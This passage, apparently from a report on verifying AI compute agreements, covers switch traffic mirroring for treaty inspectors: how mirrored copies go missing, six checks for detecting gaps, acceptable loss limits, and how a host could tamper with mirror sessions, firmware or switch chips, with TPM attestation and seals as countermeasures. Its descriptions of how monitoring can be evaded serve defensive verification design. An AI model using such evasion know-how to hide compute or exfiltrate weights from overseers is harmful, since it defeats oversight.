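Microsoft took the opposite approach and kept the volume of copies small. *Packet-Level Telemetry in Large Datacenter Networks* (Zhu, Kang and colleagues, 2015) describes Microsoft's Everflow system, which uses filters in the switches to select packets before copying them. The filters select packets that open and close TCP connections, control messages, packets that a server has marked for tracing, and a fixed fraction of everything else, such as one in 1,024. Every switch applies the same rules, so a selected packet is copied at each switch it passes through. Microsoft ran Everflow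 on 37 switches in a test cluster and 440 in a production cluster.

Zhu and colleagues calculated that, without the filters, copying the first 64 bytes of every packet at each of five switches would produce 32 Tb/s of copies in a data center with 100 Tb/s of traffic and 1,000-byte packets. Receiving them would take 3,200 servers with 10 Gb/s connections, and the copies might congest the network. With the filters, Everflow lost only about 0.001 percent of its copies, a rate that Zhu and colleagues inferred from gaps along the packets' paths.

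That figure shows that mirroring can be reliable when there is enough bandwidth for the copies. In the eight-port example, one packet in 1,024 would amount to about 3 Gb/s at the height of a burst. A planned sample is also much better evidence than an accidental one, because the inspector would know which packets the filter was supposed to select. But Everflow's way of catching every connection would not work for RoCE, whose packets lack TCP's opening and closing flags. A treaty version would need another way to make sure small flows appear in the sample.

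There seems to be no published measurement of mirror losses at 100 Gb/s or more. The nearest evidence comes from a production AI training platform, where operators use mirrored traffic to diagnose slow jobs. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the timeline of training steps, with an error below 0.3 percent, from flow records that tools such as ERSPAN collect at the switches. Each record gives the two addresses, start time, size and duration of a transfer.

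Jiang and colleagues list packet loss, retransmission and incomplete collection among the sources of noise in their data, and they designed their software to tolerate them. They don't report how many copies the switches lost. Their results suggest that the rhythm of a training job can still be detected in an imperfect record, which fits the findings from Planck. The results don't show that anyone has mirrored all of a training job's traffic. Before relying on a mirror to be complete, an inspector would have to test the actual switch with synchronized bursts at full speed, ideally comparing the mirror with an optical tap, as Zhang and Moore did.

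### When copies slow down the training job

Copies and live packets share the switch's buffer, so an overloaded mirror can also affect the traffic it copies. Rasley and colleagues measured this on a 10 Gb/s switch. They congested up to nine output ports, each by having two servers send TCP traffic to a third, with mirroring on and off. Mirroring increased the loss of live packets, but average loss stayed below 0.12 percent. Typical delays fell because the live queues had less room to grow. Only the slowest packets took longer, since TCP had to resend the lost ones. The speed of the flows didn't change noticeably.

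RoCE handles packet loss less well than TCP. According to *Revisiting Network Support for RDMA* (2018), a RoCE adapter that misses a packet discards everything that arrives after it, and the sender has to resend the missing packet and everything that followed. At 400 Gb/s and a round trip of 10 microseconds, about 120 full-sized packets are in transit at any moment. If each loss forced the sender to resend that many, a loss rate of 0.12 percent would add about 14 percent to the traffic. Newer designs such as Spectrum-X let packets arrive in any order, which should reduce how much the sender has to resend after a loss.

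This is why RoCE networks rely on pause frames, which a switch sends when a queue passes a threshold. *Datacenter Ethernet and RDMA* (2023) explains that the pause applies to a whole priority class, so it can also stop flows heading for uncongested ports. Many switches lower the threshold as free buffer space shrinks. On such a switch, a queue of copies could trigger pauses earlier than usual, even if the switch never loses a live packet. An all-reduce ends only when its slowest flow does, so a pause on one link can keep thousands of chips waiting.

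The severity of this problem depends on the kind of exchange. In a ring, each chip receives data from only one other chip, so live queues should stay short. In an all-to-all exchange, every chip sends different data to every other chip, and many flows can converge on the same port. That port then needs buffer space that the copies are taking up.

Ordinary congestion control doesn't limit the copies either. On the SAKURAONE cluster, the operators set the switches to start marking packets when a queue reaches 2 megabytes and to reach the highest marking rate at 10 megabytes. A mark on a live packet leads its sender to slow down, but a marked copy goes to the collector, which can't slow the original sender. The queue of copies therefore grows until it reaches the switch's limit.

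The obvious remedy is to set that limit low. Rasley and colleagues recommend giving the analyzer port as little buffer as possible, though their own switches' software didn't offer the setting. With long bursts, the inspector would lose few additional copies. In the example with 10-millisecond bursts, cutting the buffer for copies from 64 megabytes to 1 megabyte raises the loss from 86 to 87.5 percent. But for bursts of 0.1 milliseconds, the same change raises the loss from zero to 85 percent. The parties would therefore have to measure the bursts before agreeing on a limit.

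A host could object to the eight-port session by citing NVIDIA's warning about depleted buffers. It would have less reason to object to a session that pairs each source port with its own analyzer port of the same speed, which also gives the inspector complete messages.

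## How missing copies can be noticed

The collector's record shows the same gap whether the switch lost a copy through overload or the host withheld it on purpose. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verifying AI agreements, points out that a verifier who treats every such gap as a violation will soon ruin the agreement with false alarms. The essay calls for tests beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them.

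The most effective remedy is to rule out overload as an innocent explanation for missing copies. If each monitored port has its own analyzer port of the same speed, or the switch truncates the copies, bursts can't overload the mirror, so any gap must have another cause. Where overload remains possible, the inspector can check whether losses coincide with bursts and affect all connections about equally. Losses that occur when traffic is light or affect only one pair of servers would be suspicious, but a prover might still create bursts deliberately as cover.

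All this presupposes that the inspector notices the gap. Six checks can help, and they differ mostly in who supplies the numbers behind them.

### Port counters

Every switch port counts the packets that arrive. The simplest check is to compare that count with the number of copies that reach the collector over the same period. The inspector first has to subtract arrivals that the switch doesn't mirror, such as pause frames and damaged frames. The comparison detects losses anywhere between the source port and the collector, but it doesn't identify the missing packets.

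Timing limits the precision of the comparison. When a full 400 Gb/s link carries 12 million packets per second, reading the counter a millisecond early or late changes the result by 12,000 packets. With such an error at both ends, the comparison is uncertain by 0.2 percent over one second, but by less than 0.0001 percent over an hour. Long periods are therefore better for finding small, steady losses, but they also make cheating easier, because a host that withholds a million copies can send a million irrelevant packets later to balance the total.

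Some switches also count the copies they make. Cisco's guide to its 8000 series routers (2026) describes a packet and byte count for each mirror session, but no count of copies for each source port and no statistics for ERSPAN tunnels. If the session count is lower than the port count, the switch failed to make some copies or lost them early. If the two counts agree but the collector has fewer packets, the loss happened later.

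sFlow's samples could provide another estimate, because each one comes with the sampling rate and the port numbers, as *Measurement-based Resource Allocation and Control in Data Centers* (2024) explains. On Cisco's 8000 series, however, a port with a local mirror session can't also use sFlow, so the samples would have to come from the neighboring switch.

*The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life* (2017) describes similar checks on the data recorder at a radio telescope in West Virginia. Engineers can query the Ethernet switch for the data rate at each port, and the recorder counts the numbered packets in each block of data to find gaps. Everyone at the telescope wants a complete record, but in an inspection the counts come from the host's own switch, and the host might falsify them.

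### Numbers that the switch adds

With ERSPAN Type II, the switch numbers the copies in each session, so a gap in the numbers means that a numbered copy never arrived. Copies lost before numbering leave no gap. The ERSPAN draft by Foschiano and colleagues doesn't specify where in the switch the numbering happens, so the same overload could leave gaps on one switch model and none on another.

*Comprehensive Verification of Packet Processing* (2024) describes a switch chip that can lose copies early, where they join the main flow. The copies wait in a separate buffer and join at lower priority than ordinary packets, which are never lost at this point. If a switch with this design numbers the copies afterward, when it wraps them, these losses will leave no gaps in the numbering.

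An inspector can find out whether a switch numbers mirrored copies before or after it drops some of them by overloading a mirror on purpose. If eight busy ports feed one analyzer port and the collector receives only a small fraction of the copies, but with consecutive numbers, the switch numbers them after the point of loss. Checking for gaps in the numbers can then detect only losses on the way to the collector.

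This check is impossible on some switches. Cisco's 8000 series produces only Type II, and always sets the sequence number field to zero. An inspector who looks at a single copy might think that the switch numbers its copies, so the inspector needs to capture several and see whether the number rises. Type I, which many switches in AI clusters seem to use, has no sequence number.

Foschiano and colleagues mention that some Type II devices also count copies in 10 bits of the outer IP header's identification field. This counter may be a partial substitute, but it has only 1,024 values, so on a full 400 Gb/s link it starts over in less than 90 microseconds. It would reveal the loss of a few copies, but it can't distinguish a loss of 10 from a loss of 1,034.

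In every version, the host's switch assigns the numbers. A host that filters out packets before the switch numbers them leaves no gap.

### Numbers that the sender adds

RoCE and InfiniBand packets have their own sequence numbers, which the sending server's adapter assigns separately for each connection. A missing number can therefore reveal a lost copy, wherever the switch lost it. Even copies truncated to 64 bytes include the number.

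The packet sequence number has only 24 bits, or about 16.8 million values. A single connection that sends 12 million packets per second repeats them after about 1.4 seconds. If the collector missed exactly one full cycle, about 69 gigabytes of data would be missing, but the next number would still be the expected one. The collector's clock would show a gap of 1.4 seconds, so the inspector should check arrival times as well as numbers. If the same traffic were spread evenly over 100 connections, the numbers on each would take about 140 seconds to repeat. Designers of ordinary RoCE equipment also have to allow for this repetition. *A 40 Gbit/s FPGA-based RoCEv2 transport for detector readout* (2026), for example, describes added checks for when the numbers start over.

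Gaps in packet numbering can have several causes other than missing copies. For example, when a server requests a remote read of another's memory, the request and the packets that come back share one series of numbers, as *Revisiting Network Support for RDMA* explains. A collector that receives only one direction of the traffic will therefore record gaps.

Multipath routing can also make copies appear to be missing. *SpraySense* (2026) covers networks in which switches spread the packets of one connection over many spine switches, so the copies from any one link have gaps throughout. *OpenRDMA* (2026) describes a design that sends over four links at once, and the choice of path changes the order in which packets arrive. The inspector can avoid most of these problems by checking sequence numbers at the ports that connect directly to servers, or by merging the copies from all the paths first.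 SpraySense also uses spreading to detect faulty links, by looking for unevenness in how packets spread over the spine switches. A similar comparison could show that one spine switch was delivering too few copies.

A gap can also mean that the network lost the original packet. IETF's draft *AI Training Fabric Benchmarking* (2026) notes that operators usually run RoCE without packet loss, whereas Ultra Ethernet, a newer alternative, tolerates loss and resends packets. On a RoCE network, a gap is therefore more likely to mean that a copy is missing.

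If the receiver acknowledges a packet that appears nowhere in the record, the packet arrived and only its copy is missing. *On Calibrating Enterprise Switch Measurements* (Nechaev, Paxson and colleagues, 2009) uses this reasoning on TCP traffic to estimate how many copies are missing. The same reasoning should also work for RoCE if the mirror covers both directions.

One weakness of this check is that the prover's servers help assign the numbers, though the host's switch does not. The more serious weakness is that the check works only within connections that appear in the record. If the host withholds every packet of a connection, in both directions, the record has no series of numbers for that connection in which to find a gap.

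### Copies from both ends of a link

A packet that crosses several switches should produce an arrival copy at each one. If the second switch copied a packet and the first didn't, the first is missing a copy. If only the first copied it, either the second is missing a copy or the packet never reached it.

The overlap between two records can also be used to estimate how many packets both missed. Suppose one switch's record has 90 million copies, the next switch's has 80 million copies of the same traffic, and 72 million packets appear in both. If the losses are independent, the total is about 90 × 80 / 72, or 100 million packets. The two records together contain 98 million different packets, so about 2 million are missing from both. But all-reduce bursts hit neighboring switches at nearly the same time, so the switches lose copies of many of the same packets. If the overlap were 78 million,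 the estimated total would be about 92.3 million and the combined record would contain 92 million, so almost no packets would appear to be missing from both.

Two switches also have to count the same packets, which is difficult when traffic never stops. Alternate marking solves this by switching between two marks from one block of packets to the next, so both ends can count a block after it has passed. *MPLS Network Actions* (2024) describes a test of the method on a programmable switch chip. Three switches dropped 10, 20 and 30 percent of the packets, producing the expected total loss of 49.6 percent, and the researchers used the marks to calculate the loss on each link. A collector could count copies by block in the same way.

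Comparing the copies from the switches at both ends of a link can catch a fault or a changed setting on one switch. It misses packets that both switches leave out, which is a risk because the same organization usually runs both. The check is stronger where different organizations run the two switches, as they might on a link that leaves the data center.

### Duplicates and other errors in records from many ports

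The same packet can appear several times in records from different ports, and these duplicates can hide missing copies. If 1 percent of the copies are duplicates and another 1 percent are missing, the totals still agree. Nechaev and colleagues worked out how to deal with this at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where staff recorded traffic from October 2005 to March 2006, making 102 recordings with 869 million packets. Taps on up to ten switch ports fed a second switch, which sent the combined traffic through two SPAN ports to a workstation.

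A switch sends a broadcast packet out of every active port, so one packet could appear up to five times in a recording. Nechaev and colleagues at first treated identical packets as duplicates if they arrived within 15 microseconds of each other. This rule sometimes split four copies of one packet into a group of three and a single packet, so the sender appeared to have transmitted twice and some copies appeared to be missing. Raising the limit to 5 milliseconds covered 99.998 percent of the intervals between known duplicates, with few mistakes.

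An AI cluster would need a different rule. At 400 Gb/s, about 60,000 full-sized packets pass in 5 milliseconds, and a sender could resend a lost packet well within that time. Identifying copies by switch, port and packet number would be safer than relying on timing alone.

After removing the duplicates, Nechaev and colleagues estimated the losses in four ways. Broadcast packets that appeared in only one of two simultaneous recordings gave an overall loss of 0.007 percent. Brief drops in the number of duplicates suggested a loss of at most 0.08 percent in any recording. The other two methods used acknowledgments for missing data, counting either the acknowledgments or the missing bytes, and gave considerably higher figures. From all four methods, they estimated that the loss was below 0.1 percent in most recordings and very rarely above 1 percent.

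The estimates differ, which is a good reason to use several methods. These networks also carried very little traffic compared with an AI cluster, averaging only about 108 packets per second in each recording.

The analysis also found mistakes in the staff's account of what they had recorded. One supposed pair of recordings came from two different switches. Some recordings began or ended with traffic from the wrong ports because someone was moving the taps. More than half appeared to cover more computers than there were monitored ports, and Nechaev and colleagues concluded that many ports led to other switches that the network staff didn't know about. An inspector should expect similar errors from an honest host and check the cabling before drawing conclusions from missing copies.

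### Test packets from the verifier

The verifier can send numbered packets through the fabric and check that their copies arrive. This reveals a mirroring session that is off, a filter that excludes too much or a broken path to the collector. FMADIO, a maker of packet recorders, tests its own equipment with a thorough version of this check. Its generator fills each packet with rising numbers, so the software can check the total and every byte of the recording.

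If losses are random, about 300 test packets give a 95 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent loss, and about 3,000 are enough for 0.1 percent. Losses from overload, however, cluster in bursts of traffic. In the example of eight ports copied to one, bursts fill a tenth of the time, and the switch loses 86 percent of the copies during them. Test packets sent at an even pace would mostly pass between bursts, and the collector would miss only about 9 percent of their copies. The verifier would then underestimate the loss during bursts almost tenfold, so the test packets have to travel during the bursts.

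Test packets also need the same treatment as the real traffic. *D-Pingmesh* (2026) describes a system that located a faulty link between groups of servers even though only 4.8 percent of its test packets failed to return. The test packets had the same priority marking as the regular traffic on that link. With a different marking, they might have waited in another queue and missed the fault.

The verifier knows exactly which test packets it sent, so this check doesn't depend on the host's figures. But a host that can recognize test packets can copy all of them and still withhold copies of other traffic. One remedy is to include the test in a workload. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require the prover to send specially formatted information to network taps while a workload runs. If the prover's software had to include numbers chosen by the verifier in its ordinary transfers,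 it would be harder for a switch to treat those packets differently, though the prover would still know where they were.

Before an inspection begins, the parties could also test the whole system by deliberately dropping some copies to see which of the inspector's checks detect the loss. *Understanding the Micro-Behaviors of Hardware Offloaded Network Stacks with Lumina* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for testing RDMA adapters. Lumina can drop or corrupt chosen packets, and it mirrors all the packets for later analysis. Its capture servers need at least as much total throughput as the machines under test. A similar setup could drop chosen copies instead of the original packets.

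### An optical tap on a few random links

A passive optical tap provides a record that doesn't pass through the host's switch. The inspector can compares this record with the mirror's packet by packet, as Zhang and Moore did. They started recording the mirror before the tap and stopped it after the tap, so that delayed copies would not look like losses. They also made every packet distinguishable, and RoCE's packet numbers would help an inspector tell packets apart.

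Comparing the mirror's record with the tap's is by far the most sensitive check on the tapped link. If the host withholds one copy in 10,000 on a full 400 Gb/s link, about 1,200 packets per second appear in the tap's record but not in the mirror's. Withholding a whole connection is just as visible, even though it leaves no gap in the packet numbers.

Taps can miss withheld copies because they cover only a small share of the links. A two-layer fabric of 64-port switches can have 2,048 links between leaf and spine switches. If the verifier taps 20 at random and the host withholds copies on a tenth of the links, the chance that at least one tap is on an affected link is about 88 percent. If the host cheats on only one link, the chance is about 1 percent. Choosing 20 new links every week raises that chance to about 40 percent over a year, provided the cheating continues all year.

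The host must not know which links the verifier is recording, or it can mirror only those honestly. Moving a splitter interrupts the link, which shows the host where the verifier is recording. The verifier could instead install splitters on many links and use an optical switch, a device that redirects light between fibers, to connect a few of the splitters to recorders. Cankaya considers optical switches for this kind of sampling but warns that supply could be a bottleneck.

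The tap's record also needs checking, since Nechaev and colleagues list faulty taps and overloaded recording computers among the possible causes of loss. Cankaya mentions suitable recorders, including cards that capture two 200 Gb/s streams without loss and similar equipment that the German stock exchange uses to record trading. The tap-based check can't cover copper links, and both parties must trust the splitter and the recorder, which they can inspect together.

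### How much unexplained loss to accept

Even with all six checks, some copies will probably be missing for no known reason, and the verifier has to decide how many to accept. Accepting just one percent could leave 4 Gb/s unseen on a full 400 Gb/s link. The table shows how much traffic could go unseen on one such link and how long it would take to move 500 gigabytes, a plausible size for a frontier model's weights.

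| Unexplained loss accepted | Traffic that could go unseen | Time to move 500 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 Gb/s | 17 minutes |
| 0.1% | 400 Mb/s | 2.8 hours |
| 0.01% | 40 Mb/s | 28 hours |
| 0.001% | 4 Mb/s | 12 days |
| 0.00025% | 1 Mb/s | 46 days |

A 1 percent tolerance leaves 4 Gb/s open, which is 400 to 4,000 times the limit of 1 to 10 Mb/s between servers that MIRI suggests to prevent large training runs. That would be enough for DiLoCo, a training method in which servers exchange data only occasionally. In MIRI's experiment, DiLoCo's traffic peaked at 0.15 to 0.20 gigabytes per second (1.2 to 1.6 Gb/s), less than half of the 4 Gb/s.

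These figures apply when the prover can choose which copies disappear. If the switch lost 1 percent of copies at random, copies of 99 percent of a hidden job's packets would still reach the collector. The verifier can therefore accept more loss where it has good evidence, such as from taps, that the loss is random. It should also set the loss limit for each link in bits per second, because a percentage allows more hidden traffic as the link gets busier.

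The acceptable loss depends on what the verifier wants to know. A verifier can tolerate heavy random losses when using traffic volume to detect ordinary training. In MIRI's experiments, ordinary training averaged about 1 to 3 gigabytes per second between servers, compared with about 10 kilobytes per second for answering prompts. Even if the mirror lost 86 percent of the training traffic at the lower rate, the rest would still be about 14,000 times the prompt traffic.

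Proving that a cluster stays below MIRI's limit is much more demanding. On a full 400 Gb/s link, unexplained loss could be no more than 0.00025 to 0.0025 percent. But a link that complied with the limit would carry almost no traffic, so its mirror should not overflow. The verifier could therefore reasonably insist on no unexplained loss.

Other checks need only samples. A random loss of a few percent would slightly shrink the samples that Baker and colleagues propose. Scher and Thiergart propose rerunning small segments of a declared training run, so the verifier needs complete data only for the segments it picks. If copies are missing from one of those segments, the verifier should not just pick another, because the prover could then make any incriminating segment incomplete. The verifier would have to limit how many segments can be incomplete.

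Hashing whole messages tolerates much less packet loss than hashing each packet separately, because a message's hash can't be matched if any of its packets is missing. One of the 15.6-megabyte pieces in the earlier all-reduce example takes about 3,800 packets. If 0.1 percent of packets were lost at random, only about 2 percent of such pieces would arrive complete. The share would be 68 percent at 0.01 percent loss and 96 percent at 0.001 percent loss.

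The limit on missing copies is strictest for a check that no results of secret work leave the data center. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes limiting the amount of outgoing traffic that a permitted computation doesn't predict, and every missing copy adds to that amount. Cankaya and colleagues therefore require their gateway to miss nothing. For the block of 256 chips with 0.77 Gb/s of outside traffic, a 1 percent loss could hide 83 gigabytes per day. Cankaya estimates that about 100 bits per second could leak even past well-designed taps, though this figure still needs testing. Keeping missing copies below that rate would mean losing no more than about one part in 8 million of the traffic. This is realistic at such low volumes, because an ordinary 10 Gb/s analyzer port would have more than ten times the capacity it needs.

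## Who controls the mirror, and how that control can be checked

On an ordinary switch, the host can alter both the mirror and the figures that the verifier uses to check it, so a limit on missing copies gives the verifier little assurance. The host's staff create the mirror session, and the same switch supplies the port counters and log entries that would reveal a change.

The mirror depends on several layers. The session's settings are at the top, and administrator accounts and central controllers can change them. The network operating system turns these settings into rules, firmware and a driver pass the rules to the switch chip, and the chip copies the traffic. A host needs more skill to tamper with a lower layer, but the verifier is less likely to notice. Most safeguards protect one layer and depend on every layer beneath it.

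### Session settings

An administrator can delete a mirroring session, remove a source port from it, add a filter, shorten the copies or send them to another address. Each change takes seconds with ordinary commands. If the host deletes the whole session, copies stop reaching the collector at once. If it removes one port out of 15, the volume of copies falls, as it could if the job paused. A filter that excludes one pair of servers may leave no visible sign.

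The simplest safeguard is to read the settings regularly and compare them with the agreed version. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* similarly advises network operators to compare each device's settings with the last authorized version and to watch mirror sessions continuously. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and 22 other agencies from 13 countries issued this advisory in August 2025 to warn of intruders who had been breaking into routers at telecom companies and elsewhere since at least 2021. In some cases, the intruders turned on SPAN, remote SPAN or ERSPAN on routers they had taken over.

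The advisory is good evidence that anyone with administrator access can change mirror sessions on working equipment, although the intruders turned mirroring on to spy and a verifier would worry about a host turning it off.

Periodic checks miss short changes. A full 400 Gb/s link can carry a frontier model's weights in ten seconds. If the host added a filter to the mirror at a random moment and removed it ten seconds later, a check every ten minutes would have a 1.7 percent chance of catching it.

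Logs can cover the time between checks. A switch can send an entry to the verifier's own server for every login, command and restart as it happens, and the host can't edit or delete an entry that has already arrived. The switch should also send a short message every second, so that the verifier notices when the stream stops. These measures are meant to counter tactics like those of the intruders in the 2025 advisory, who deleted logs, turned logging off or stopped devices from forwarding entries to central servers.

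However, the switch's own software writes the entries. NSA and its partners warn operators not to rely on the ordinary device log alone on Cisco equipment that can run a separate software container, because intruders have used such containers to avoid detection. They advise also checking the container's logs, records of administrators' commands and traffic measurements made outside the device. These measures help against an administrator who misuses ordinary commands, but not against a host that has altered the logging software.

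### Administrator accounts and central controllers

Operators of large clusters usually configure switches through a central controller, which sends a stored template to hundreds of them. One person with access to the controller can therefore remove every mirror session in seconds and restore them just as quickly. (On InfiniBand, a single program, the subnet manager, has similar control over routes.) The verifier would notice if copies from every switch stopped at once, but an honest host could cause the same gap with a faulty update.

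The intruders in the 2025 advisory captured login traffic on routers, probably to obtain administrators' passwords and take over more devices. Stronger passwords and better login checks keep outsiders away from the mirror, which both parties should want, but they don't restrain the host, because it already has all the passwords.

A treaty could instead require both parties to approve any change to the mirror. The host would write the proposed change in a file and sign it. The verifier would check the file and add a second signature, and the switch would accept the change only if it had both signatures. Current switches would probably need new software for this, and the check would be only as reliable as the switch's operating system.

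The parties could also put the check outside the switch, in a gateway that all management commands must pass through. But the gateway's owner could use it to send its own commands. An optical splitter on the cable between the gateway and the switch couldn't block false commands, but it would let the other party see every command that reaches the switch, provided the commands are unencrypted or both parties have the key. The parties would also have to block any other way of sending commands to the switch, such as the console port that technicians use for repairs.

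Joint approval is best limited to the mirror session and whatever determines which traffic it copies. The host has to be able to replace a broken module at any hour without waiting for a foreign official, and a verifier who could veto every change could hold up the host's business.

The verifier has to check more than the mirroring session's own settings. A host could leave the session untouched and change the routes so that a hidden job avoids the monitored ports. It could also reduce the buffer for mirrored copies, or fill the rule table that mirroring shares with other functions. Routes also change automatically when links fail, so the verifier can't approve each change in advance. It would have to approve the rules for choosing routes and receive a log of the routes chosen.

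### The network operating system

An altered switch operating system defeats most of these safeguards. It could list a mirror session as active, report plausible counters and send normal log entries while programming the switch chip with a different rule. The copied packets would then be the verifier's only evidence of what the mirror was doing.

Intruders known as BlackTech have already replaced the firmware on certain Cisco routers and hidden their changes, according to NSA's *People's Republic of China-Linked Cyber Actors Hide in Router Firmware* (2023), a joint advisory by American and Japanese agencies. The altered firmware let them log in without leaving entries in the router's log. On some routers, they also removed telltale lines from the output of legitimate commands, so an administrator checking the router's settings could get false results.

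BlackTech altered routers, often small ones in branch offices, and the advisory doesn't mention altered mirror sessions. Still, a host would find it easier to alter its own switches, because it has physical access to them and can take as long as it likes.

Cisco (2023) replied that the intruders had mostly got in with stolen or weak administrator passwords and that there was no sign they had exploited flaws in its products. It also said its modern devices have secure boot, which blocks altered software from running. Cisco has an interest in defending its products, but NSA and its partners also recommend replacing older equipment with devices that have secure boot.

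Secure boot relies on digital signatures. The maker computes a hash of each approved piece of software and signs the hash with a secret key. The switch stores the matching public key, or a hash of it, where ordinary software can't change it. When the switch starts, its first program uses this key to check the signature on the next program, which checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. If even one bit of a program has changed, its hash no longer matches the signature and the switch stops booting.

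A signature shows who approved the software, but not whether the software is suitable for an inspection. An old version with a known weakness also has a valid signature, so the switch should refuse versions below an agreed number. Some large cloud companies build their own network operating systems, often from SONiC, and may control the signing keys. Secure boot on such a switch would accept any software the host signed. The verifier would need to build the software from source code and check that its hash matches that of the software on the switch.

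### How remote attestation works

Secure boot makes the switch refuse altered software, but a remote verifier can't see whether the check took place. Remote attestation gives the verifier evidence of which software the switch started. It uses a small security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which holds secret keys and never releases them. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024), published by the IETF as RFC 9683, describes the method for switches, routers and firewalls.

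When the switch starts, each program computes a hash of the next one before running it. It sends the hash to the TPM and adds an entry to a log. The TPM has between 8 and 24 registers for these hashes, and no program can write a chosen value into them. A program can only extend a register, which means that the TPM combines the old value with the new hash and stores the hash of the two:

new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

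Suppose the switch starts three programs with hashes A, B and C. The register's final value depends on all three hashes and their order. If someone later deletes B from the log or swaps A and B, the log entries no longer produce the value in the register. Resetting the register requires a restart, which also begins the measurements again.

A companion standard, RFC 9684, *A YANG Data Model for Challenge-Response-Based Remote Attestation (CHARRA) Procedures* (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2024), defines the messages for collecting this evidence. The verifier sends a fresh random number and a list of registers. The TPM signs a short statement, called a quote, containing the random number and a digest of those registers. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, which rules out an old quote. It then recomputes the register values from the log and compares its entries with reference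 hashes for the approved software.

The verifier has to choose which registers to request. The example request in the standard is for registers 0 to 7. By the convention that Fedorkow and colleagues describe, these hold measurements of the firmware, the program that loads the operating system and the secure boot settings. Measurements of the operating system's own components go into registers 8 to 10, so a verifier who copied the example would learn little about the software that manages the mirror.

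Large switches may have several line cards, each with its own TPM. A single request can collect quotes from all of them, but Birkholz and colleagues don't specify how the verifier learns which TPM belongs to which card. The parties would have to record that during a physical inspection. The response can also include the time since the last restart, but the TPM doesn't sign this figure, so altered software could change it. The TPM does sign its own clock information, which includes a count of restarts.

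### Whom the verifier has to trust

Attestation begins with a program that nothing else has measured. If that program gives the TPM a false first hash, no later measurement can be trusted. Fedorkow and colleagues leave protecting the program to the device's manufacturer, which might store it in read-only memory.

The maker usually also supplies the reference hashes and signs the certificate that identifies the switch's TPM. If China were checking an American data center full of American switches, it would have to trust an American company for both. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to withstand foreign governments, let alone their own.

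The two standards are probably less of an obstacle because they are public. A Chinese negotiator would surely notice that one of RFC 9683's three authors works for the NSA, but engineers from Huawei and Cisco worked together on RFC 9684.

The verifier could avoid part of this problem by installing its own keys. Fedorkow and colleagues allow a switch's owner to inspect the device, program local keys into it in a secure place, and use those keys instead of the maker's. A treaty could give the verifier the same right. The verifier could then identify the switch without relying on the maker's certificate, but it would still need to know what the approved software does.

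A dishonest switch might also present an honest switch's quote as its own. To prevent this, each switch has one key that proves its identity and another that signs quotes, and the certificates for both give the same serial number. It is harder to detect when someone moves a TPM from a genuine switch to a counterfeit, which may then look authentic to the verifier. Fedorkow and colleagues therefore advise the owner to protect the device physically. But in an inspection, the owner is the party under suspicion, so the verifier would need protection against the owner.

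### Why a clean start does not prove that the mirror is running

Suppose a switch starts on Monday with the approved software, and the host creates the agreed mirror session five minutes later. The verifier requests a quote, and every check succeeds. On Wednesday, an administrator deletes the session. On Friday, the verifier requests another quote with a new random number. The TPM signs it, and every check succeeds even though the session no longer exists.

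The attestation worked correctly. The deletion changed a setting and a rule in the switch chip, but not any program that the switch had measured on Monday. The random number proves that the TPM answered on Friday, but the measurements still date from Monday. Fedorkow and colleagues say the goal is to show that software and configuration were "authentic and unmodified when the device started", and they leave continuous checks of running software to other researchers.

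Many network operating systems run on Linux, which has a function that measures programs and files as the system opens them. On switches that support it, this could reveal a new program that the host had started, but not an approved program carrying out an ordinary command to delete a mirroring session, or a program that someone had changed in memory after it started.

A better design would record each change to the mirror in the TPM. Fedorkow and colleagues suggest that designers might separate rare, important events, such as configuration changes, from routine measurements. A switch for treaty use could reserve one register for the mirror. If an administrator deleted a session and restored it ten seconds later, the operating system would extend the register twice. The host couldn't undo either extension without a restart, so a quote taken a week later would still reveal both changes, even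 if they fell between periodic checks of the settings.

The design works only if the operating system keeps recording changes accurately. A host that could alter the running system could also stop the recording. The NSA and its partners advise operators to compare both the stored software and the software in a device's memory with known good versions. But if the comparison runs on the switch itself, altered software could interfere with that too.

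### The driver and the switch chip

A driver below the operating system translates each mirror rule into entries in the switch chip's tables. An altered driver could accept a correct rule and write a different one. Every setting and log entry would look normal, and reading the rule back might not reveal the change, because the reply comes through the same driver. Signatures and start-up measurements can cover the driver's file and any firmware the switch loads into the chip. But chip makers usually keep this code secret, so the verifier could confirm that the driver was the maker's version without knowing everything it did.

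Even if all the software is genuine, the TPM quote can't show whether the switch chip copied a packet, skipped it or ran out of buffer space. The TPM stores measurements of programs and settings, and it isn't connected to the circuits that copy traffic. The quote can therefore be good even when an overloaded analyzer port is losing most of the copies.

The chip itself could also be compromised. A host can't easily change a finished chip, but a government might persuade the maker to build in a hidden function, or replace the chip before installation. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, who concluded that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture is sufficient against a highly capable adversary. The dangers include tiny changes to the material of individual transistors and the substitution of another piece of silicon inside the package, neither of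 which a software update can repair.

This risk is lower with a chip whose function the owner loads after manufacture, because the factory doesn't know what the chip will do. Cankaya cites a German network card for classified government networks as an example. Such a chip may be fast enough for a tap on one link, but a switch that forwards 51.2 Tb/s needs a specialized chip.

A hidden function in the switch chip seems much less likely than a deleted session. It would take years to prepare and would have to work for traffic that its designers couldn't fully predict. But if it exists, none of attestation, logs and joint approval would reveal it. The verifier needs an independent record of some of the traffic, such as the one from optical taps on random links, to check whether the chip copies faithfully.

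### Seals and physical monitoring

Physical protection prevents some attacks that software can't detect, such as moving a TPM, replacing a switch or swapping the cables on two ports. The parties could enclose a switch in a locked case with seals that are hard to copy, photograph the seals and put cameras around the rack. An inspector would later compare the seals with the photographs.

The enclosure has to allow airflow and repairs. Fans, power supplies and optical modules fail, and a cluster may have hundreds of switches, so it would make sense to keep these parts accessible to technicians and seal only the main board, the console port and the cable to the collector. The host would give notice before opening a sealed part, except in an emergency, and the verifier would inspect the switch and request a new quote after each opening.

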